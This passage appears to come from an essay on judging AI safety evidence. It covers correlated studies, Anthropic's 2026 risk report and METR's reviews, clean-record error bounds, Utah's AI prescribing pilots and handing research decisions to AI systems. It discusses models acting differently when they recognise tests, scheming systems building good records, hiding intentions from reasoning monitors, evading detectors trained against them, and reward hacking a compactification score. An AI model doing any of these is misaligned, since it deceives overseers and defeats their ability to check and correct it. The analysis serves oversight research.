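independent estimates. Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.3 count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7. If each has a typical error of 4 percentage points, their average has a typical error of 2.4 points, compared with 1.3 if they were independent.

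Adding more studies soon stops helping here too. At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred estimates count as about 3.3 independent ones, which is already close to the limit of 1/0.3 for any number of estimates. Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.1 count as about 5.3, so a team gains more from making its studies less alike than from running a thousand similar ones.

The formula gives only a rough guide because real studies don't all overlap equally. It also assumes the errors average zero, so it doesn't account for any bias that pushes every estimate in the same direction.

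Checking studies in pairs can miss some overlaps. Suppose you toss two fair coins, then place a third heads up if they match and tails up if they don't. Any two of the coins are independent, but all three show heads a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth expected from three independent coins. Similarly, three studies could all be misleading more often than comparing each pair would suggest.

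Correlations can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to manipulate its own training, which would make every study that had ruled this out unreliable at once. In a reply to the paper, one reader compared the problem to finance before 2008, when analysts estimated how mortgage losses move together using data from years when house prices had only risen. Better arithmetic would not have made up for the missing data on falling prices.

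### Whether people will simply discount AI-made research

Another reply is that the paper overstates the risk of overconfidence. Researchers will notice that some of the agents' work is poor without knowing which parts, so they will give all of it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones would. On this view, the main problem is wasted effort.

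This is probably right about some teams, and it would make them safer. But discounting each study separately doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a cautious team lets each pass multiply the odds by only 1.1 instead of 3. After ten passes, it is 72% confident, which is below the 83% justified in the example. After a hundred passes, its odds are almost 14,000 to 1, although the shared assumption still means that no more than 5 to 1 is justified. The team needs to limit the total weight of studies that could all fail for the same reason.

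In a reply to the paper, someone who tests robots and other physical systems suggests that part of the task is easier than the paper implies. Engineers can list the situations that matter, such as different tools, task lengths and kinds of user, and count how many the tests have covered, instead of making one vague judgement. The tester concedes that this doesn't help when evidence overlaps or when a system changes its behaviour because someone is measuring it.

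Others hope that AI systems will build a complete theory of alignment, which would make accumulated test results less important. A team would still need evidence such as test results to judge whether the theory's assumptions hold for the model it wants to use.

### A risk report built from eight claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines eight claims into one judgement about the danger from misaligned models. The first three are that the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that the misbehaviour Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that the models are very unlikely to have severe undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. The other claims cover misalignment that appears only in certain situations, the safeguards that would limit the harm, whether Anthropic has considered the right dangers, and models that somebody has deliberately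 made misaligned.

The overall rating for this danger was "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The third claim, that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", shows why overlap matters. Anthropic supports it with four arguments. Two conclude that such misalignment is "unlikely", one from experience with earlier models and the other from tests of the new ones. The other two conclude that it is "somewhat unlikely", one from how Anthropic trained the new models and the other from its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial. The overall claim is therefore stronger than the conclusion of any single argument.

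Combining several arguments into one safety judgement can be reasonable if the arguments are different enough. Suppose each one alone would reduce the estimated chance of hidden misalignment from 50% to 20%. Four independent arguments would reduce it to 0.4%, but four versions of the same argument would leave it at 20%.

At least one weakness could affect several of these arguments. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If models behave better when they recognise a test, the tests of the new models would be less reassuring, and so would the record of earlier models, so far as it comes from similar tests. Such models might also hide their abilities when tested for them, which would undermine the first claim. In March, METR (2026) had already warned that models' awareness of being tested weakened the alignment assessment in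 Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

Checks that rely on the models' written reasoning may also share a weakness. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists training that exposed this reasoning to pressure from graders among the incidents disclosed in the August report. If graders reward reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to leave out its bad intentions, making every check that reads the reasoning less reliable. Mowshowitz also criticises Anthropic for conceding objections without changing its conclusions. That can be reasonable if Anthropic had already allowed for the objections, but a reader can tell only if the report shows how much weight each argument carries.

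The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which may share blind spots with the models under assessment.

### METR's reviews

In October, three METR researchers published a review of this part of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess is that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They give less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

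The reviewers therefore accept the conclusion but not much of the support for it. If the assessment depends mostly on one argument, it is only as good as that argument, and the argument that a model has limited capability stops holding as models improve. A team that applied the "low" rating to a more capable model would be relying on the parts of the report that the reviewers found weakest.

Jurkovic and colleagues are also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Like a single check, the whole assessment may have a high miss rate. Suppose it would rate the risk "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is higher. A reader who starts at even odds should then be only 58% confident that the risk is low after seeing that rating. These figures are invented, but they show how a report with many findings can still be weak evidence.

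The reviewers saw some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would have been too confident in the safeguards.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. They assessed Anthropic's evidence and collected none of their own, so their agreement shouldn't count as a second, independent finding that the risk is low.

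METR had much more access for its work on a different danger, that AI systems will automate AI research itself. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

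More access gave METR richer evidence but didn't make that evidence easier to combine. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check how far the evidence behind them overlaps.

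### Mapping what the evidence depends on

One remedy Bowkis and colleagues suggest is a Bayesian belief network, which engineers already use in safety cases for other technologies. It is a diagram with a point for each assumption, study and conclusion, and arrows showing what depends on what. The team attaches a probability to each point, and a program calculates what the results together imply. The ten-study example is a small network, with one assumption connected to all ten studies.

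Drawing the network can show a team which doubt matters most. In the example, the team's confidence depends most on the 20% chance that the assumption is false. If the true figure is 10%, their confidence should be 91%, but if it is 40%, their confidence should be only 71%. A team that can't agree on this figure knows to investigate the assumption next.

The network can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed, though, and the probabilities are still judgements. The number of probabilities also doubles with each yes-or-no factor that a result depends on. With ten factors, a full description needs 1,024 probabilities, so the team has to simplify.

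In practice, a team could keep a list of the datasets, models and assumptions behind each study. If someone finds a fault in a dataset, the team can see at once which studies to recheck. One participant in the discussion of the paper had been building prototypes to display this kind of information, but had not yet found one useful enough to replace an ordinary way of working.

### Replacing a large body of research with a few studies

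A team could ask an agent to pick the most important papers, then base its assessment on those. The team would have less to combine, but it would have to trust the agent's choice. The agent might choose the clearest papers and leave out a messy one that contradicts them.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a more ambitious method called compactification. An agent would periodically carry out a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research had found. A second agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions would earn a higher score, which developers could train agents to raise. People could then examine perhaps five studies closely instead of skimming a thousand.

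The weakness is that the score measures agreement with the original papers, whether or not they are right. If a thousand papers wrongly assume that the model can't recognise a test, the five highest-scoring studies will lead the second agent to the same wrong conclusions. An agent could also score well by hiding a list of the original papers' conclusions in its write-up, a form of reward hacking. The team would need to check that the new studies support their conclusions without help from the old ones. Bowkis and colleagues propose this as research and report no trial of it.

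### Using methods that can fail separately

The most direct way to reduce overlap is to choose methods that fail for different reasons. Suppose five of the ten studies assume that the model can't recognise a test, and the other five assume that researchers can interpret its internal activity correctly. Each assumption has an independent 20% chance of being false. Ten passes now favour safety by 24 to 1, so the team's confidence is 96% instead of 83%, without any extra studies.

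Even a weak study can be worth running if its errors are independent of the other studies' errors. In the original example, an eleventh study of the same kind leaves confidence at 83%, but a pass in a study with different weaknesses raises it to 88%, even though that pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

But methods that look different may have a common source of error. Researchers might double-check a set of tests with a tool that reads a model's internal activity, but train that tool on examples from the same tests. Two methods can also use the same poor definition of honesty, or code written by the same agent. Before counting two results as separate evidence, the team should ask what single mistake could make both wrong. Someone who took no part in either study is more likely to think of such a mistake.

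A team can also test how well its process handles errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one group prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, while a second group, with help from agents, tries to find them. If the first group plants the same false assumption in several papers, the team can see whether the second group notices and, if so, whether it becomes less confident in its final assessment.

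## When to trust the AI system itself and not only its checked work

Agents can produce more research than a team can check, and nobody knows how to check some of it. For work it can't check, the team has to rely on process-focused evidence, which is evidence about the system that did the work. This includes the system's track record, its behaviour on tasks with known answers, how its training generalises, and what goes on inside the model. A scheming system could deliberately earn a good record, which weakens all evidence from behaviour.

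### What a clean record shows

Suppose a researcher picks 100 of an agent's log summaries at random, checks each one against the log and finds no errors. If the agent got 3% of its summaries wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time, because 0.97^100 is roughly 0.05. She can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. In general, if she finds no errors in *n* independent checks, she can have the same confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

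| Checks without an error | Error rate could be as high as | Chance that 50 unchecked results are all right at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 3% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

These rates are upper limits. If the researcher thought every error rate equally likely before checking, her best estimate after 100 clean checks would be about 1%. One error in those 100 checks would raise the limit from 3% to 4.7%, and she would need nearly 160 checks in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 3%.

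The limit holds only for tasks like the ones she checked. If 90 of the summaries covered hour-long runs and ten covered week-long runs, she has only ten clean checks of week-long runs, and the error rate on those could be as high as 26%. The record also applies to only one version of the system. When the developer releases a new version, the old record is a reason for optimism, but she has to start counting again.

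This bound also holds only for errors the check can catch. If the check misses a fraction *b* of errors, the true error rate after *n* clean checks could be as high as 3/(*n*(1 − *b*)). After 100 clean checks, the error rate could be as high as 7.5% if the check misses 60% of errors, and nearly 60% if it misses 95%. A team can estimate *b* by planting errors. But if reviewers share a wrong idea of what honesty is, an agent could pass every check on questions about honesty and be wrong every time.

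### Loosening oversight in stages

A team can reduce its checking as an AI system's record grows. Utah is trying this in a pilot that began in October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

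If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, up to 3% of prescriptions could still be wrong when the system starts issuing them without prior approval. After 500 cases without errors, up to 0.6% could be wrong, or 60 of the next 10,000. That error rate may be acceptable for a cream that patients can stop using, but it would not be for a dangerous drug.

The weekly sample is meant to detect a rise in the error rate. If the rate rises to 5% and a physician checks 20 random prescriptions a week, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one error in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks, assuming she recognises every error in the sample.

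Utah also limits what the system may do. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which lasts twelve months, the company can't use its exemption for services outside its written proposal, so the system can't take on tasks on which it has no record. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system renews existing prescriptions. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and about 10% of prescriptions are later checked at random.

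In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the renewal pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They said that the system must prove consistently safe in one phase before the next begins, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot.

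The officials invited the board to look at how often the system and the physicians agree. But a physician who sees the system's recommendation first may approve it out of automation bias, so 100 approvals are weaker evidence than 100 independent checks.

An alignment team could handle log summaries in much the same way, returning to full review whenever the model changes or someone finds a serious error. Staging suits work that consists of many similar tasks and does little harm when it goes wrong. A team that lets an agent train its own successor won't have 500 earlier cases to learn from and may not be able to undo that decision.

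### Evidence about work that nobody can check

A record of accurate log summaries gives little reason to trust the same agent's view of how a much more capable model will behave. The team can get more relevant evidence from the rediscovery tests described earlier. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, February 2026), Greenblatt suggests basing these tests on unpublished research, and names the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk as organisations that have some. But the tests can use only answers that people have already found, so they leave out questions that people get wrong.

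Greenblatt also wants to test whether a system applies its full ability to a job it hasn't practised. He imagines giving a huge amount of resources to a system that nobody has trained to forecast, and asking it for the best forecasts it can make. A system that tried its hardest might train a copy of itself for the job and combine several approaches. If the system instead wrote one confident page and stopped, the team would have reason to worry about its other ungraded work.

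The length of the work is a smaller obstacle. If a system will work for months at 50 times human speed, a trial a fifth as long can still cover several years of human work. Greenblatt thinks the main difficulty is that people might need years to check what the trial produced.

Knowing how training generalises could help with this gap. Greenblatt proposes varying the quality of oversight and the length of tasks in training, then measuring how the resulting systems behave on harder tasks. Suppose graders spend ten minutes on each answer when training one version of a system, an hour for another and a day for a third. Experts then test all three on difficult questions with known answers. If the versions oversell 30%, 15% and 6% of their answers, their honesty depends heavily on how well graders could check answers in training, which is a reason to trust them less on work that nobody can check.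 If the figures are 5%, 4% and 4%, good behaviour is more likely to carry over to such work.

The trend could still break down on questions too hard for experts to grade. Greenblatt doubts that real measurements would be this clean, and he reports no results.

Inspecting a model's internals could reveal whether it treats a claim as false while asserting it. This might expose overselling even in an argument too hard for anyone to judge. It would not expose an honest mistake, because a model that accepts a wrong argument would look much the same on inspection as one that accepts a right argument.

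The detector needs a track record too, on cases where researchers know whether the model is being honest. The team also needs a reason to think that it works on harder material. False alarms also limit its use. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 statements are knowingly false, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. It flags 67 statements, of which only 18 are knowingly false.

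Developers can ruin a detector by training the model against it, since the model may learn to hide the signal and keep overselling. They can more safely use the detector only to compare finished models and discard those that fail, though doing this many times will also favour models whose overselling the detector misses.

### Deferring on a single question

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out a "track-record" argument for a researcher to drop her own opinion once a system has a better record than she does. Suppose the system gets 90% of some yes-or-no questions right and she gets 70%, with independent errors. When they disagree, the system is right 79% of the time, so she loses accuracy by overruling it unless she has a good way of telling when it is wrong.

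Lange rejects a general rule of dropping one's own reasons, because the system may not have considered everything she knows and its past success can make it seem infallible. On Lange's view, she should treat its answer as one reason among others. She should withhold or revisit deference if

- the question is outside the domain in which people have validated the system
- there are signs of bias or recurring errors
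- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees
- she has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise she should defer.

The exception for new evidence is easy to abuse. Chanda's physicians often rejected correct advice, and many presumably thought they had good reasons. A researcher who overrules a system because of new evidence should be able to name that evidence. The exception for unvalidated domains matters more in alignment, because it covers most of the work that nobody can check. Lange's rule gives a team no general permission to defer on that work, however good the system's record is elsewhere.

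### When agents could replace their overseers

Some researchers have asked when people could stop overseeing the research. In 2025 Clymer proposed comparing the risks of stopping with those of continued human oversight, instead of requiring perfect safety. Human overseers leak secrets and make mistakes, and eventually they can't keep up with the work. In Clymer's example, agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day. A person who spent one minute on each would need 167 hours a day, so human approval would be a formality.

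Clymer argues that handing the work to AI agents is safer than keeping people in charge if the agents meet two conditions. They must be more capable than the people they replace in every way that matters for the task, including anticipating threats and noticing where they might be wrong. They must also be more trustworthy, which requires them to be about as safe as they appeared in tests and to stay that way until they finish.

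Clymer expects trustworthiness to be harder to show. One argument for trusting an agent is that if it behaved well in tests similar to the real task, and wasn't faking, it would be unlikely to change suddenly when the task began. If the real task is much larger than any test, the agents could approach it in small steps, testing one another on slightly harder work each time and fixing any problems. Clymer compares this to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a small push but leaves the bowl after a large one.

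Without repair, small losses would add up over many steps. Repair depends on agents noticing each other's faults, so Clymer requires their failures to be no more correlated with each other than with human failures. Copies of a single model would probably not meet that requirement, because even different models share many errors. Clymer doesn't know whether the comparison with the bowl holds for AI systems, but argues that sufficiently capable agents could investigate this as well as people could.

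Good behaviour in tests can also mislead when the AI isn't faking it. One reader of the proposal imagined a kind, well-behaved musician who takes charge of economic policy and does great damage. The musician's character hasn't changed, but the new job requires judgement the old one never tested. Clymer replied that developers must separately show that the agents are as skilled as top human experts. For conceptual research, this again raises the problem of who can judge that skill.

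Clymer also suggests how to tell when more human research would add little. Under supervision, agents first study whether people should hand the work over. Human researchers then check a sample of the agents' logs to see whether the agents considered certain objections. If a researcher raises 20 objections and the agents had already dealt with all of them, up to 14% of her further objections could still be new to them. The check doesn't cover objections that wouldn't occur to her.

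### Systems that improve their successors

Greenblatt uses "deference" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. He mostly assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately. Even then, the systems must work carefully on tasks that nobody can check, and show good judgement when they get little feedback. They must keep this up through the equivalent of years or decades of human work, and let a designated group of people correct them or shut them down. He suggests the abilities and judgement of top human safety researchers as a reasonable target.

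The first systems wouldn't have to be perfect, because part of their job would be to make later ones better. Greenblatt describes a system as being in the "Basin of Good Deference" if it is good enough to make its successors more aligned, wise and competent. Suppose the first system has 100 serious flaws. After ten generations, about 11 remain if each system leaves its successor with 20% fewer flaws, but there are about 620 if each leaves 20% more.

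Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but not about how easy it is to reach. Improving a successor's judgement is the weak point, because it is itself an open-ended task whose results people can't check well. A team would see the first step or two, and would have to tell a 20% improvement from a 20% decline by counting flaws it may not recognise.

Staying in the basin could also take a lot of effort. Greenblatt thinks it might take a negligible amount, or ten times as much as making the systems more capable. His tentative personal estimate is that systems that start well have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month, but getting them to start well is much of the difficulty.

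Another objection is that safety researchers disagree so much that nobody knows what good judgement would look like. Greenblatt replies that several prominent researchers with very different views would all have good enough judgement, and that poorer judgement within that range might make the work five times slower without ruining it. This is plausible when an experiment can expose the mistake, but less so when one mistaken belief, such as that a model can't recognise tests, determines whether the systems build a dangerous successor.

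Deference can also be partial. For instance, people could keep making the strategic decisions while agents ran the experiments, until later systems had shown better strategic judgement. This would limit the damage from a single error of judgement, but it would slow the work wherever people remained involved.

### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they rely on an AI system not to do them serious harm, even though it could. They hand over decisions when the system in effect makes them, even if a person formally approves each one.

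A company that gives an agent unrestricted access to its computers is trusting it a great deal, even if people choose every experiment. The company would be trusting the agent much less if the agent chose every experiment but ran them in a sealed environment.

Evidence that a system is honest and obedient may be enough to justify handing over trust, but not decisions, because an honest system can still have different priorities from the team or accept more risk. Kokotajlo compares this to a charity choosing a chief executive, where a candidate might always obey the board and still lead the charity in a direction the board would regret. His group expects most powerful developers to hand over trust too early, while the risks are still high, and decisions too late, when human involvement mostly slows things down.

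Critics doubt that the distinction between trusting an AI system itself and trusting only its checked work is clear enough to use. A company's employees could destroy the company if they all acted together, but few people would say that the shareholders have handed over trust to them. One critic would rather ask how strong the checks and balances are, and whether power lies with one AI system or several competing ones.

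Another reader pointed out that people can hand over decisions without noticing, by basing them on briefings that an AI system wrote. A research lead who picks next month's experiments from an agent's shortlist has already handed over part of that decision. She could find out how much the shortlist affects her choices by sometimes writing her own list before reading it.

Greenblatt says the deference he has in mind is close to a complete hand-over of decisions, at least on safety within an AI company. A common objection to handing over decisions on a larger scale is that people would lose their say. Forethought, a research organisation, answers that on several plausible views the quality of decisions matters more than democratic input, and that a compromise could keep people involved in the decisions they care about most. Forethought's answer doesn't justify a research team handing over decisions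 now, because the team can't yet tell whether the system would make better ones.

### Handing over early or buying time

The case for an early hand-off depends on dangers outside the team's control. If a less careful rival is only months behind, a team that keeps testing may leave its own systems too little time to help. Greenblatt argues that a developer in this position should defer to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. He expects such systems to be easier to oversee and less likely to scheme than more capable ones. They would also be fast enough, because if people need several months to prepare, it matters little whether the systems then work 20 or 500 times faster than people.

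He also thinks buying more time is much better than deferring in a rush. Building good tests takes a lot of human labour and judgement, which AI systems can't easily speed up before they are ready to be deferred to. He expects testing to be a mess if developers have only a few months, and much easier if they have a few years. The six-week delay Anthropic announced in November is short by that measure.

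Whether a team should hand off now or keep testing depends on the outside danger. Suppose a hand-off today has a 30% chance of ending in disaster, six more months of testing would reduce that to 15%, and a successful hand-off ends the outside danger. If waiting carries a 5% risk of an outside disaster each month, the total risk of waiting is 38%, so the team should hand off now. At 2% a month the total is 25%, so it should wait. If an agreement with rivals cut the monthly risk to 0.5%, the total would fall to 18%.

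No team could measure these probabilities well, and Greenblatt says he is very uncertain how to estimate the chance that deference would succeed. The monthly risk may also fall while the team waits, if a government acts or the rival has setbacks. After a failed hand-off, the team might be unable to benefit from either development.

The people estimating the outside danger may exaggerate it, since a company that wants to go faster can always point to a less careful competitor. Greenblatt also warns that a company might ignore its systems' advice to slow down, or order them to proceed as fast as possible, which would lose some of the benefit of deferring to them. A team considering an early hand-off should first find out whether its company would follow such advice.
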